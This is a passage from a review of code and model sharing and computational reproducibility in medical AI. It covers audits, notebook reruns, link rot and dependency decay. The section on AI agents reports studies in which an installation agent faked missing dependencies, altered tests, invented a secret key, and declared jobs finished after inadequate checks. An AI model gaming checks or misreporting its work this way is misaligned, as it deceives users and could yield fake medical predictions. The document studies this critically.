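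In every year, fewer than 20% of the PubMed papers mentioned one of the four sites, and the rate barely changed. The rate rose at the conferences, but at least 58% of recent papers at one conference, Machine Learning for Healthcare, still mentioned none of the sites. Papers that used electronic health records had the lowest rate, and those on biomedical subjects such as genomics had the highest.

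To enter the PubMed sample, a paper had to mention electronic records or healthcare as well as AI, which favours the kind of work in which sharing is least common. The search also rejected any paper whose PubMed record contained words such as "review", "survey" or "education". This filter was meant to remove articles that report no new research, but it would also remove a study whose abstract mentions a review of patient charts.

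A search for site names wrongly counts papers that only used somebody else's tool from GitHub, and it misses code in a supplement or on a university website. In the data from Sounack and colleagues, about 88% of the 447 links led to GitHub, GitLab or Zenodo, and another 75 articles had their code in an appendix. Searching for those three names would have missed roughly a quarter of the 522 articles.

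Wu and colleagues checked their search method by reading 30 randomly chosen papers. Both the search and the manual check found that 7 of the 30 papers (23%) shared code, but the totals matched only because the search's errors cancelled out. The reported accuracy of 87%, with precision and recall both at 0.71, means that the search found five of the seven papers with code, missed two, and wrongly counted two of the 23 without code.

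They would not cancel at other rates. If t is the true share of papers with code, r the recall and f the share of papers without code that the search wrongly counts, then the search reports

r × t + f × (1 − t).

With r = 5/7 and f = 2/23, a true rate of 12% would appear as 16%, and a true rate of 53% would appear as 42%. The search therefore probably overcounts code sharing among PubMed papers, where sharing is rare, and may undercount it at the conferences, so the true gap between the two groups could be wider than the measured one.

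The check shows that the method is of some use, but thirty papers are far too few to correct the figures in this way. By Wilson's method, 7 of 30 is compatible with a true rate across the 2,610 papers of anywhere from 12% to 41%. The estimate of precision is even less certain because it rests on only seven papers, and its interval runs from 36% to 92%.

The best-known figure from this work, that 74% of the papers "rely on private datasets or do not share their code", is hard to reconcile with the rest of the results. It implies that 26% both use public data and share code. Yet Wu and colleagues found code for only 24% of papers with any citations, and not all of those can have used public data. By their own counts, the share of papers that use private data or don't share code should be above 76%, and probably well above it.

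Their estimate of private data use is clearly too high. They searched for the names of well-known public datasets and concluded that roughly 65% to 75% of papers each year used private data. In the 30-paper check, the search found public data in a third of the papers, but human readers found it in half. The 74% figure combines this estimate with one that is roughly right on average, so it is best treated as loose evidence that most papers lack public data, public code or both.

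### Why OpenRad's 1,694 papers give no sharing rate

*OpenRad* (Vrettos, Papadaki and colleagues, 2026) describes a searchable catalogue of radiology AI models that are public or have public code. The team searched PubMed, Scopus and the preprint server arXiv and found 5,239 records up to December 2025. They removed 985 duplicates and 1,832 papers that were not about a radiology AI model. Of the rest, they excluded 704 that had no open code or model and 24 that described datasets. The catalogue includes the remaining 1,694.

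The searches only returned papers that contained the word "github" or the phrase "open access", which in PubMed had to appear in the title or abstract. Most papers without shared code would never have entered the 5,239 records, and a paper that gave its GitHub link only at the end of the text would have been missed too. Dividing 1,694 by the sum of 1,694 and 704 gives 71%, six times the rate Lee and colleagues found for deep learning models, but these search limits make it an unreliable estimate of how many radiology AI papers share something.

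The 71% therefore describes papers that already advertised something open. The 704 may be more informative, because even in this favourable group, 29% of the papers on radiology models had neither code nor a model available. Some probably used "open access" to describe their data, and others may have promised code that was never released, but Vrettos and colleagues do not separate these cases.

OpenRad also records whether each repository contains trained weights and lets users filter by this. Vrettos and colleagues report how common each scan type, architecture and performance measure is among the 1,694 models, but not how many of the models come with weights. Such a count would still leave out models whose authors released nothing.

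### Medicine as a whole, 2016 to 2021

AI papers share code far more often than other medical papers did a few years ago. Hamilton, Hong and colleagues (2023), in *Prevalence and predictors of data and code sharing*, combined 105 earlier studies covering more than 2.1 million medical articles. For articles published between 2016 and 2021, they estimated that 0.3% declared public code (95% interval 0% to 1%) and that 0.1% had retrievable code (0% to 0.3%). They saw no meaningful rise over time.

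The second estimate comes from 21 studies whose researchers checked for the code themselves. Together, these studies found code for 21 of 3,843 articles (0.5%). The pooled figure is lower because 16 of the 21 studies found none, and the pooling method gave a study of about 100 articles nearly half the weight of one with over 1,000.

Much of the gap between 0.1% and 12.2% comes from which papers are counted. Medical articles include small trials, laboratory work and surveys, whose authors may have analysed their data in menu-driven software and had no code to share, while developers of prediction models nearly always have code. The publication years also differ, as Hamilton and colleagues cover articles up to 2021, while many in the newer review are from 2024 and 2025.

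Private requests to authors for code usually failed, with success rates of 0% to 23% across five studies. When the article had promised code on request, success rates ranged from 0% to 43% across four studies. The samples were small, the largest with 130 requests, but they suggest that code described as "available on request" often cannot be obtained.

### Machine learning conferences and their 2025 dip

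General machine learning, where sharing code is an established habit, is a more demanding comparison. Hicsonmez, Samet and Marlet (2026), in *Position*, examined 55,377 papers from between 2021 and 2025 at five leading conferences, two in computer vision (CVPR and ICCV) and three in machine learning broadly (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS). Software extracted every web address from each paper, and a language model chose the one most likely to lead to the authors' own code. The software then tried to download the repository, and the language model looked for training code, inference code and weights.

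Their yearly tables add up to 25,376 papers (46%) with training or inference code and 11,656 (21%) with weights. Weights are missing from most papers in this field as well, including more than half of those with code.

The 2022 conference papers can be compared fairly directly with Lee and colleagues' audit of radiology journals. At the four conferences held that year, 42% of papers came with training code and 20% with weights. In the radiology audit, 22% of deep learning papers had training code and 11.5% had a usable model, roughly half the conference rates. The real gap is probably wider, because the conferences also accept theoretical papers with no trained model to release.

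Simkó and colleagues found a code repository for 74% of the 2022 papers at MIDL, a technical conference on medical imaging. That was a higher share than at any of the five large conferences. Only 16% of the MIDL papers came with a trained model, compared with 31% at CVPR, the large conference closest in subject. Medical imaging researchers seem to have started posting code routinely before doing the same with models.

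Automated counts can find far more code when they search a paper's full text instead of only its abstract. Hicsonmez and colleagues cite an earlier count that searched only the abstracts of papers from ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS in 2024 and found code for 20%. They searched the full text of papers from the same three conferences and found code for 49%.

Hicsonmez and colleagues also report a marked decline in code sharing at all five conferences in 2025, which their tables only partly support. The rates below are shares of the papers they downloaded, and compare each conference's 2025 edition with the previous one (2023 for ICCV).

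| Conference | Training or inference code | Training code | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVPR | 46.3% → 44.1% | 43.3% → 38.7% | 29.3% → 26.0% |
| ICCV | 48.0% → 41.0% | 46.1% → 35.0% | 30.1% → 25.4% |
| ICLR | 53.0% → 53.0% | 49.3% → 46.6% | 21.9% → 22.6% |
| ICML | 44.1% → 44.4% | 40.5% → 39.4% | 15.7% → 15.9% |
| NeurIPS | 51.0% → 49.3% | 47.2% → 36.4% | 21.0% → 16.7% |

Training code became less common at all five, but the share of papers with any usable code held steady at ICLR and ICML, and the share with weights rose very slightly at both. One NeurIPS figure for 2025 looks odd because it implies that only two thirds of the repositories with inference code also had training code, compared with 92% the year before. If that is a counting error, the fall in the first column for NeurIPS is too small.

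Part of the decline may also reflect how recent the conferences were. Training code fell most at ICCV and NeurIPS, which took place in October and December 2025. Hicsonmez and colleagues collected their citation counts in January 2026. If they downloaded the repositories at about the same time, authors had had only weeks or a few months after these conferences to upload their files. Consistent with this, 24% of the repositories downloaded for ICCV 2025 papers had neither training nor inference code, up from 14% for 2023. Authors may still add code to some of them, as some MIDL authors did after their conference.

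The language model's accuracy is also uncertain. Hicsonmez and colleagues adjusted its instructions until its answers matched human ones on 100 papers, and then judged the remaining errors to be marginal. A method nearly always does well on the examples used to tune it, so a fresh sample would have been a better test. The team believes the model is more likely to find code and weights that are not there than to miss ones that are. That would make the true rates a little lower than the reported ones, but it would not explain a year-to-year fall unless the errors had also changed.

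## Attempts to run the shared code

Two researchers ran thousands of shared biomedical notebooks, and most stopped with an error. Other teams have repeated far fewer analyses by hand, and they often got stuck trying to work out how the original authors had selected and prepared their data.

### From 27,271 notebooks to 879 matching outputs

A Jupyter notebook is a file that combines code, explanatory text and the output saved from the last run. Software can easily rerun the code and compare the new output with the saved one. Samuel and Mietchen (2024), in *Computational reproducibility of Jupyter notebooks from biomedical publications*, did this for papers in PubMed Central, a free archive of full biomedical articles. In March 2023 they searched the archive for articles that mentioned both GitHub and Jupyter, and collected 3,467 articles whose repositories held 27,271 notebooks.

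The study's software built a fresh environment for each Python notebook it tried, installed the dependencies and ran the code from top to bottom. A run succeeded if it reached the end without an error. The software then checked whether the results matched the original output.

| Stage | Notebooks | Share of Python notebooks | Share of the stage before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found | 27,271 | | |
| Written in Python | 22,578 | 100% | 83% |
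| Rerun attempted | 15,817 | 70% | 70% |
| Dependencies installed | 10,388 | 46% | 66% |
| Finished without an error | 1,203 | 5.3% | 12% |
| Same output as the original | 879 | 3.9% | 73% |

Sounack and colleagues report that only 5.3% of the notebooks ran from start to finish. They don't give the denominator, which is all 22,578 Python notebooks, including 6,761 that the software never tried to run. Samuel and Mietchen themselves give a success rate of 7.6%, based on the 15,817 notebooks the software did try to run. Of the notebooks whose dependencies installed, 11.6% finished.

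The number of notebooks with declared dependencies is less clear. According to the abstract, all 15,817 had them, but according to the results section, only 11,818 were in repositories with a dependency file. If a repository had no such file, the software installed a standard set of data science packages and ran the notebook anyway.

Of the 9,100 notebooks that stopped with an error, 6,588 (72%) needed a module that was missing or would not load. Another 1,249 (14%) could not find or open a file, usually because the authors had not uploaded their data or had used a path that existed only on their own computer. In 390 cases (4%), the code used an undefined name. The software recorded only each notebook's first error, so a notebook that stopped at a missing module may also have lacked its data.

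Some of these notebooks would have run after manual fixes. Samuel and Mietchen note that a missing module is often easy to fix by hand, and their software did not use containers even where authors had supplied them. The 7.6% is therefore roughly the success rate of a user who follows the standard installation steps and gives up at the first error. However, Samuel and Mietchen also cite a smaller study in which researchers tried some fixes by hand and still reproduced only 3 of 22 notebooks from five papers.

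The 7.6% is a rate for notebooks from all of biomedicine, not for papers or for medical AI. The notebooks include tutorials, demonstrations and 114 files whose names begin with "Untitled". About three quarters of the notebooks are in repositories that contain ten or more, so a few large repositories can change the result a lot.

These figures are easy to misread, as the comparison between journals shows. Only 26 of the 1,684 notebooks from the journal *iScience* raised an error, which Samuel and Mietchen take as a sign of better reproducibility. But only 1,203 notebooks finished in the whole study, so at least 455 of the *iScience* notebooks neither raised an error nor finished. Most of those probably never got past installation.

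Listing dependencies seems to matter for the output as well as for installation. Only one of the 324 notebooks that finished with different output came from a repository with a dependency file, compared with at least 353 of the 879 with identical output. When no dependencies were listed, the software may have installed different package versions from those used originally, and a different version can change a number without causing an error.

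Samuel and Mietchen had run the same test in 2021, and they conclude that reproducibility is low but improving. One measure did improve, with the share of finished notebooks whose output matched rising from 62% to 73%, but the share of attempted notebooks that finished fell from 9.5% to 7.6%.

Code in R, the other main language of prediction research, may run somewhat more often. *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (Matter, 2026) cites a study of the Harvard Dataverse archive in which 25% of R files ran on the first attempt.

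### Rebuilding the patient groups of 28 studies

Working code is little help in reproducing a study if nobody knows which patients were included. In *Reproducibility in critical care* (2017), Johnson, Pollard and Mark examined 28 studies that used MIMIC, a public database of patients from one Boston hospital, to predict deaths among intensive care patients. The studies contained 38 experiments, which differed in the patients they included, the hours of data they used or the deaths they counted. For each experiment, the team reselected the patients from the published description, then compared the group's size and death rate with those in the paper.

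The rebuilt patient groups should have matched the published ones, since both came from the same database. In about half of the experiments, the rebuilt group was more than 25% larger or smaller, and it was usually larger. In the worst case, it had 21,969 patients instead of 10,202.

Seven groups matched exactly, but in all seven the number of patients was fixed beforehand. Four experiments used a ready-made set of 4,000 patients from a public competition, and three used a random sample of a stated size. Of the 31 groups the team had to rebuild from selection rules, none matched exactly and 17 were off by more than 25%.

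The papers often left out rules that their authors must have applied, such as the minimum length of stay or whether a patient's second admission counted. Three papers on longer-term mortality reported death rates at least ten percentage points below those in the rebuilt groups. Johnson and colleagues think these papers excluded patients who died in hospital, which may have seemed too obvious to mention. Some wording was also ambiguous. "Medical intensive care patients" could mean patients in the medical unit or patients treated by its doctors, and some patients belong to only one of these groups.

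One of the closest matches was a study whose first author had described the patient selection at length in a PhD thesis. The rebuilt group had 10,696 patients, compared with 10,066 in the paper. Code would have settled most of the questions about patient selection, because a database query has to include every rule, but only 3 of the 28 papers came with code.

The team fitted a plain logistic regression to each rebuilt group, and in 64% of comparisons it did at least as well as the best model in the original paper. The complicated models may have added little, or the rebuilt groups may have contained patients whose deaths were easier to predict. Nobody can tell which without knowing who was in the original groups.

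Some of the mismatch came from the team's own choices. They used a newer version of MIMIC than many of the papers had, and that version defines the start and end of an intensive care stay slightly differently. They also did not contact the authors, because they wanted to test what a reader can do with the paper alone.

### Repeating regressions from shared data

Regression models do well in audits because they fit in a table, but repeating one from the authors' own data has proved hard. *Challenges in the computational reproducibility of linear regression analyses* (Jones, Barnett and colleagues, 2026) examined a random sample of 95 health papers that appeared in *PLOS ONE* in 2019 and reported a linear regression. Of these, 68 included a statement that their data were available, but the files for 25 of the 68 lacked what was needed to repeat the regressions, which left 43.

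The team then randomly chose 20 of these papers and repeated three regression models from each. They could reproduce eight papers (40%), though with so few the 95% interval runs from 22% to 61%. If the 40% held for all 43 papers with usable data, a reader could reproduce about 17 of the original 95, or 18%.

The main difficulty was matching columns in the data file to variables in the paper. In other cases, authors had not said which variables they adjusted for or which patients they excluded. The same kinds of omission stopped Johnson and colleagues, although the analyses here were much simpler. Jones and colleagues propose a correspondingly modest remedy: a data dictionary whose labels match the paper, the analysis code, and a table showing where each model appears and what went into it.

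Whether an attempt fails may depend partly on who makes it. The project team acknowledges in *Paper 32*, its online report on one of the papers it examined, that other statisticians might have more or less success because everyone handles data a little differently. Attempts can also go better under easier conditions. At a Swiss event described in *Insights from the SwissRN Computational Reproducibility Hackathon 2025* (2026), 19 participants tried to repeat five published analyses and at least partly succeeded with four.

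### Does the quality of the documentation matter?

Shared code should reduce failures caused by undocumented choices, because it records those choices. To test this, Gundersen, Cappelen and colleagues (2025), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI*, started with the ten most cited empirical AI papers from each of 2012, 2014 and 2016. They dropped eight of these 30 papers because they would have required new data or special hardware. They found both code and data for seven of the remaining 22, and only data for the other 15, so they wrote the code for those themselves. They allowed 40 hours per paper and did not contact the papers' authors.

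The team counted each run of one method on one dataset as an experiment. They called a paper reproduced if every experiment they completed supported the original conclusion, and partly reproduced if only some did. The numbers did not have to match exactly.

| | Fully reproduced | Partly reproduced | Failed | No result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code and data (7 papers) | 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Data only (15 papers) | 1 | 4 | 5 | 5 |

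The team reproduced, at least in part, 86% of the papers with code and 33% of those without. With so few papers, a gap this wide would arise by chance about 6% of the time. The evidence is stronger for full reproduction, which succeeded for 5 of the 7 papers with code and 1 of the 15 without. That gap would arise by chance less than 1% of the time.

The label "fully reproduced" is generous, because one of the five papers received it after the team had completed one of its ten experiments. The team completed every experiment for only three papers, none of which had shared code.

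Gundersen and colleagues also conclude that the quality of the documentation does not matter as long as authors share the code. Sounack and colleagues, by contrast, want clearer expectations for documentation.

The study provides little support for the conclusion, because the team found poorly documented code in only one of 22 papers. Only papers that share code can have poorly documented code, and six of the seven papers with code were successes, so almost any fault in shared code will appear mostly among successes. By the same analysis, failing to specify the random seed was the best predictor of success among the 20 problems the team recorded, even though nobody would recommend leaving the seed out.

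The study does support sharing code even when it is untidy. I expect this to hold in medicine too, at least for people who can read the code and have a week to spend on it. A hospital physicist who wants to try a model on local scans may have neither the time nor the background, and depends much more on written instructions.

Other features of the study apply less well to medical AI. The median paper had about 1,700 citations, and one paper introduced XGBoost, a widely used software library. Code like that gets far more testing than the repository of an ordinary radiology paper. Every paper the team attempted had public data, whereas in the audit by McDermott and colleagues only about 55% of machine learning papers on health used a public dataset. The team could also train models afresh because it was testing methods, while a hospital that wants the published model needs its weights.

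The findings about data probably transfer best. In five papers the dataset online differed from the one described, and four papers did not explain how the data were divided for training and testing. The team reproduced none of these papers, which is consistent with the results for the intensive care studies and the *PLOS ONE* regressions.

The notebook rerun offers weak evidence that documentation helps. Notebooks with identical output had 0.73 text cells per code cell, compared with 0.49 for those with different output. But careful authors probably both write more text and list their dependencies, so the text itself may not explain the difference.

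### An audit of models on a hospital platform

The studies above dealt with analyses or methods. *Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform* (Kadoury, Hussin and colleagues, 2026) describes what happens with finished medical models. PACS-AI is open-source software that runs imaging models inside a hospital's own network, and six Canadian hospitals have installed it. The team audited every model in the platform's registry along with its repository. Their summary lists ten families of models, for images ranging from heart ultrasound to spinal MRI.

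Several models had no checkpoint, the saved file that holds the weights. The adapters that connect the heart ultrasound models to the platform would not build from a clean start because model files were missing. One of the missing files was for the part that recognises which view of the heart an image shows, so that each image goes to the right model. Another model's information sheet named the wrong type of scan. None of the affected models has reached clinicians. Each must first have its defects fixed and pass a silent test, in which it runs on real patients' scans but clinicians do not see the results.

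Kadoury and colleagues do not say how many models had each defect, so the audit gives no failure rate. It is also unclear how many of the missing files were absent from the original releases and how many were lost when other groups adapted the models for PACS-AI. Still, specialists had selected these models and were trying to use them, and a list of the platform's capabilities would have shown none of the problems.

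The team also saw the same model's performance change with the version of PyTorch, the library that runs the networks, because some versions processed the images differently. They now ship each container with ten benchmark exams so a hospital can check that its copy gives the expected predictions.

A complete, packaged model can run reliably. Three heart angiogram models that members of the team had helped to develop received 607 jobs at the Montreal Heart Institute in June and July 2026 and completed 515. All 92 failures occurred because the patient's study contained no images of the kind the models take as input.

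### Can AI agents revive old repositories?

Much of the work in these studies is finding missing packages, reading error messages and trying again. AI agents, which are language models that can run commands and react to the results, are well suited to this. They probably make installation much easier when the missing parts are still publicly available. They cannot recover unreleased weights, and they sometimes make up a missing part and report success.

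The closest test on medical code is in *LLM Agents Making Agent Tools* (Wölflein, Ferber and colleagues, 2025). Its system, ToolMaker, takes the address of a paper's repository, a short description of a task and an example input. One agent reads the documentation, installs the dependencies and downloads any required models. The system then writes a function to perform the task, runs it on the example and checks whether the output looks plausible. If it does not, the system diagnoses the error, rewrites the function and reruns it from the clean installation.

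ToolMaker completed 12 of 15 tasks correctly (80%, with a 95% interval of 55% to 93%), as judged by over 100 automated tests. Most of the tasks came from pathology, radiology and molecular biology. ToolMaker used GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and current agents would very likely do better. But the ToolMaker team picked the tasks, and a random sample of medical repositories would include many with no weights to download.

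*Are the Majority of Public Computational Notebooks Pathologically Non-Executable?* (2025) used a language model to identify missing modules, and installing them let notebooks run considerably further. Where data files were missing, the language model generated synthetic ones, which can show that a program works but can't reproduce a medical result. Of 3,729 notebooks rerun with synthetic data, 5.9% ran completely and another 31.1% ran further than before.

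Studies in which agents reproduce whole papers provide less evidence about old repositories. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) tested Claude Code and Codex only on tasks whose code had already given identical results in three manual runs, so it excluded broken repositories. Hans and Bilionis (2026), in *Coding-agents can replicate scientific machine learning papers*, released twelve workspaces produced by a Codex agent, but these come from scientific machine learning rather than medicine. In *REPRO-Bench* (2025), the best agent judged the reproducibility of social science papers with only 36.6% accuracy, but the benchmark's scores are too old to describe current agents.

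For general software, success rates are high but depend heavily on how success is defined. Matter reports that SetupX, an agent built to install repositories, passed on 92 of 100 Python repositories, compared with 73 for Claude Code. The study behind those figures also compared two ways of checking an installation. 90% of repositories passed when a program only inspected the code for missing packages, but 38% passed when the packages had to load.

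Agents also stop too early. DeployBench, a test that Matter describes, checks whether an agent has installed a repository well enough to run an experiment from the original paper. In 102 of 181 failures, the agent declared the job finished after running checks that did not cover the experiment.

In its own experiments, Matter tested what agents do when a correct installation is impossible. The test repositories needed a package the agent could not legitimately get, for example because it was on a private server. An agent could therefore pass a repository's tests only by writing a fake replacement or altering the tests. SetupX did this in all 16 runs without a rule against it, and in 15 of 24 runs with an explicit rule in its instructions.

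Matter removed a necessary component from each of three real repositories. All three components were available from public sources, and the same agent, SetupX, found and restored them correctly. In a fourth repository, the missing item was a secret key that was not available anywhere. SetupX invented a key and changed the test to accept it.

None of these repositories was medical, but the same problem could affect a medical model. If the trained weights were missing, an agent could load untrained ones and still produce a risk score for every X-ray. If the preprocessing package were missing, the agent could write its own version, and the scores might look reasonable.

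Better instructions can reduce the problem. Matter built a simpler agent with a direct rule against faking dependencies and a clear way to stop and report that it was stuck. He saw no fabrication in 16 runs with two language models. Existing agents achieved the same result only after further changes to their tools and, for one of them, a new prompt that put less weight on passing tests. Anyone who revives a model this way still needs known outputs to compare it with, like the file of test scores in the *CXR-Risk* repository, and few authors provide such a file.

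## Why links, software and hosted models stop working

Some of the code that failed in these reruns probably worked when its authors published it. The web pages, software libraries and hosted models that a paper relies on keep changing after publication.

### Links that fail from the start

Some links have only ever worked for the author. Authors who are logged in to a hosting site can open their own private repositories, so the link seems to work when they paste it into the manuscript, but everyone else gets an error page. *A sharing practices review of the visual search and eye movements literature* covered 223 papers, of which 78 claimed to share data, code or other material. Readers could not access the material for eight of the 78, and five of those eight linked to projects on the Open Science Framework, a free site for research files, that the authors had left private.

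Some of the 38 links that Sounack and colleagues could not resolve led to a user's profile. This does little harm, because a reader may recognise the right repository among the public ones listed there. A mistyped address often gives the reader no clue to where the repository is.

Journals sometimes publish a paper after noticing that its code link doesn't work. *Peritumoral habitat radiomics predicts axillary lymph node metastasis in breast cancer*, a paper on a model for breast MRI, was printed with a query that describes the paper's GitHub address as "invalid or inaccessible" and requests a correction. The sentence before the query describes the code as publicly available.

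### Links that fail later

Other links work for months or years and then break. The owner of a repository can delete it, make it private or rename it. GitHub forwards visitors from a renamed repository to its new address, but only until the owner creates another repository under the old name. Links to project websites are more fragile. *Ten simple rules for writing a paper about scientific software* warns that links to GitHub Pages, the websites GitHub hosts for projects, can break when a repository changes owner. Correcting a broken link in a published paper requires a formal erratum.

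University pages tend to disappear when the people who maintain them leave. Mangul, Mosqueiro and colleagues (2019), in *Challenges and recommendations to improve the installability and archival stability*, point out that graduate students and postdoctoral researchers build much of the software in computational biology and host it on academic web pages that they cannot maintain after their contracts end. Private domains also lapse when nobody renews them. *An assessment of data and code sharing in research*, an audit of studies on ageing, describes a paper that sent readers to wikiflic.com for code that analyses how fruit flies feed. The domain, which nine articles referred to, had expired by the time of the audit and redirected visitors to a site advertising lewd images.

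Whole hosting sites can close too. Gitorious shut down in 2015 and Google Code in 2016. *CODE beyond FAIR* reports that these closures made more than 1.4 million projects unreachable. That may overstate the loss, since Google still offers the old Google Code projects through a static archive (Calano, Weigle and Nelson, 2025, *GitHub Repository Complexity Leads to Diminished Web Archive Availability*). Readers who know about the archive can recover a project there even though the printed link no longer leads to it.

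Trained weights are often at greater risk than code because authors store them separately. GitHub blocks ordinary uploads of files larger than 100 MB, so authors use services like Dropbox, where the *CXR-CVD-Risk* group put its weights. The link then breaks if the account holder deletes or moves the file, stops sharing it or closes the account.

*Research Artifacts in Software Engineering Publications* (2024) reports that, among artefacts from software engineering papers published from 2017 to 2022, links had died for 32.6% of those on temporary drives, where shared links can expire, but for only 6.4% of those on GitHub. Dropbox links don't necessarily have a time limit, so the 32.6% figure is only a rough guide to what may happen to medical weights. But if the pattern holds in medicine, many repositories will still be online after the links to the weights they need have died.

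### How many code links still work

Mangul and colleagues made the largest count of broken links to biomedical software. They collected 36,702 links from papers that ten computational biology journals published between 2005 and 2017, keeping only links that appeared near words such as "code", "software" or "available". Almost 28% no longer worked, with about 16% returning an error and 12% not responding in time. The team manually checked more than 900 of the links that timed out.

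In *Cited But Not Archived*, Escamilla, Klein and colleagues (2024) found a much lower rate of dead links, 6%. They took links from 2.6 million papers on arXiv and PubMed Central, but counted only links to four sites that specialise in hosting code. Judging by the rates for each host, this choice probably explains most of the difference between the two studies.

| Links to | Mangul and colleagues: papers from 2005–2017 | Escamilla and colleagues: papers up to 2022 | *Research Artifacts in Software Engineering Publications*: papers from 2017–2022 |
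|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub | 2.4% dead | 5.2% dead | 6.4% dead |
| SourceForge | 7.0% | | |
| Bitbucket | | 24.1% | |
| Zenodo and similar services | | | 7.1% |
| Personal homepages | | | 11.8% |
| Temporary drives | | | 32.6% |
| Anywhere except GitHub and SourceForge | 29.7% | | |
| All links in the study | 28% | 6.0% | 9.4% |

GitHub links fail less often partly because they are newer. In the sample that Mangul and colleagues studied, the share of software on GitHub or SourceForge rose from 1.6% in 2012 to 13% in 2016, so most GitHub links had had little time to fail. Across the sample, 41.9% of the links in papers from before 2012 were dead, compared with 17.5% in papers from 2012 onwards. But age can't explain all of the gap, because even the lower figure is several times the rate for GitHub.

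The link failure rate in software engineering papers also rises with age, from 4.8% for papers published in 2022 to 29.8% for those from 2017. If links in medical papers fail at a roughly similar rate, an audit done two years after publication, like Lee and colleagues' audit of radiology papers, will find more code than a reader who follows the same links three years later.

The 6% rate probably understates how often code that researchers write for their own papers is unavailable. Escamilla and colleagues included links to tools that authors had only used, and popular tools have maintainers. They also counted a link as live if the server returned a page, so an empty repository passed. The audit of ageing research used a stricter test and could confirm that code was available for 81% of the papers that declared it.

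### What archives have saved

A dead link matters less if an archive has a copy of the material. Software Heritage, a non-profit organisation, copies public source code along with its history. Web archives such as the Internet Archive save web pages, including the pages on which GitHub displays a repository.

Escamilla and colleagues found 68% of the cited repositories in Software Heritage, and at least one saved page in a web archive for 81% of the links. Coverage was much worse for the 2,823 repositories whose links had died. About a third of these (932) were in neither kind of archive, and another 31% were only in web archives, which leaves about 37% in Software Heritage.

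Web archives seldom save enough of a repository to run its code. Calano and colleagues compared GitHub repositories with the Internet Archive's copies and found that the archive held less than 5% of a repository's source files on average, and none for most repositories. The share was about 15% for files linked directly from the repository's front page, and it fell the deeper a file sat in the folders. A reader may therefore find the README, with its instructions for running the program, but not the program itself.

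Dead repositories are probably less well covered because many vanished before Software Heritage first visited. For repositories it had not copied by publication, the median wait from the first paper that cited them to the first copy was 360 days, though the wait has been getting shorter. Software Heritage last copied another 7,440 repositories an average of 253 days before publication, so its copies may lack the final changes that produced the published results.

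Neither archive does much to preserve trained weights. Software Heritage collects source code, does not aim to save packaged program files, and never crawls Dropbox folders. Archives can also close. In *Examining persistence of European open repository infrastructure*, Davidson (2026) classifies as dead more than a fifth of Europe's open repositories, the online collections where institutions keep papers and data. About 12,000 scholarly works refer to content in these repositories that is no longer available at the stated address.

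### Installing a 2019 repository in 2026

Code that is still online can stop working because the software around it has changed. Suppose a group published a chest X-ray model in the summer of 2019 and listed TensorFlow, a library for neural networks, and NumPy, a library for numerical work, as dependencies without giving versions. In 2026, a hospital physicist follows the group's instructions, and the installer fetches the newest release of each library. Both libraries have changed since 2019.

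The program stops at the first line that uses tf.contrib, a collection of experimental functions that came with TensorFlow 1. TensorFlow's developers removed it in version 2.0, released in September 2019, a few months after the group posted its code. They moved some functions to the main library and others to separate packages, and dropped the rest without a replacement. The physicist has to find a substitute for each function the program uses and judge whether it calculates the same thing.

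Once the physicist gets past that, the program stops again in the preprocessing code, at np.float. This was NumPy's second name for "float", Python's built-in type for decimal numbers. NumPy's developers began to warn against the name in version 1.20 (January 2021) and removed it in version 1.24 (December 2022). The physicist can replace it with "float" and get the same numbers as before, but only if they know that the two names meant the same thing.

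Rewriting someone else's code is risky, so the physicist may prefer to install TensorFlow 1.15, the last series of version 1. The installation fails with an error that no such version exists, because TensorFlow's developers built 1.15 for Python 3.7 and earlier, and the physicist's computer has a newer Python. Installing Python 3.7 alongside it solves both this problem and the previous one, since the newest NumPy that runs on Python 3.7 still accepts np.float.

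TensorFlow 1.15 then fails to start. It needs another library, protobuf, and sets a minimum version but no maximum, so the installer chose a release from after 2022. That year, protobuf's developers dropped support for a kind of file that old versions of TensorFlow contain. The physicist has to install an older protobuf by hand, although that library appears nowhere in the group's code.

The last obstacle is the graphics card, which does the arithmetic for most neural networks. The official TensorFlow 1.15 packages use version 10.0 of CUDA, Nvidia's software for running calculations on its cards, but Nvidia's cards from the 2020 generation onwards need version 11 or later. The physicist can still run the model on the computer's ordinary processor, which is slow but good enough for a few hundred X-rays, though retraining the model that way could take weeks.

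None of these steps is hard for someone who has done them before. Similar problems stopped many of the notebooks in the last section. Mangul and colleagues measured the effort by giving students up to two hours to install each of 98 randomly chosen biology tools. When the students followed the instructions exactly, 57% of the tools failed to install. The students could then add missing dependencies and edit the code, which took another 70 minutes on average. Some tools still failed because they needed software that was no longer available.

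The share of tools that failed permanently is unclear. The abstract gives 28%, but the main text reports that repairs failed for 66% of the tools that failed the first test, which works out to about 38% of all 98 tools.

### Why pinned versions help for a while

Pinning a dependency means naming the exact version the code needs. If the group in the example had pinned TensorFlow and NumPy, the installer would have requested the right releases and the physicist would not have run into the tf.contrib and np.float errors. Pinning also guards against changes that cause no error, such as the performance shifts the PACS-AI team saw between PyTorch versions. Yet most of the repositories that Sounack and colleagues inspected set no version limits.

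The group would have needed a lock file to prevent the protobuf problem, because pinning those two libraries would not have been enough. A lock file records the version of every installed package, including the dependencies of dependencies. Authors can create one with a single command while their code still works, but nobody can reliably create one afterwards.

Even a complete lock file can stop working, because it only lists packages that someone else must keep online. Each package is built for particular versions of Python, operating systems and types of processor, so newer computers may be unable to use the packages listed in a 2019 file. The file also doesn't control which graphics card the code runs on. A container includes its own copy of Python and the libraries, which removes several of these problems, but it still uses the host machine's graphics card and driver.

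Old software versions also keep their security flaws. Python's developers stopped fixing version 3.7 in June 2023, so a hospital's IT department may well refuse to install it on a network that holds patient records. A research group can check a paper by running the outdated software on an isolated computer, but if a hospital wants to use the model every day, somebody has to update the code and confirm that it still gives the same predictions.

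### When the vendor withdraws the model

Researchers who use a hosted model never have its weights. They send text or images to a vendor's servers and record the answers. Once the vendor retires the model, nobody outside the company can repeat the experiment, however carefully the researchers documented it.

Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues (2026), in *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications*, measured how soon the models used in published studies are retired. They used GPT-4o to read 61,077 PubMed abstracts from January 2022 to March 2026 and find studies that had applied a named language model to a biomedical task. They then looked up the retirement dates of the 50 most common models. This gave 8,931 mentions of a model in 5,242 papers, since many papers tested more than one. Two people checked 50 of the extractions and found them 96% accurate. Most of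 the errors were models that GPT-4o had missed.

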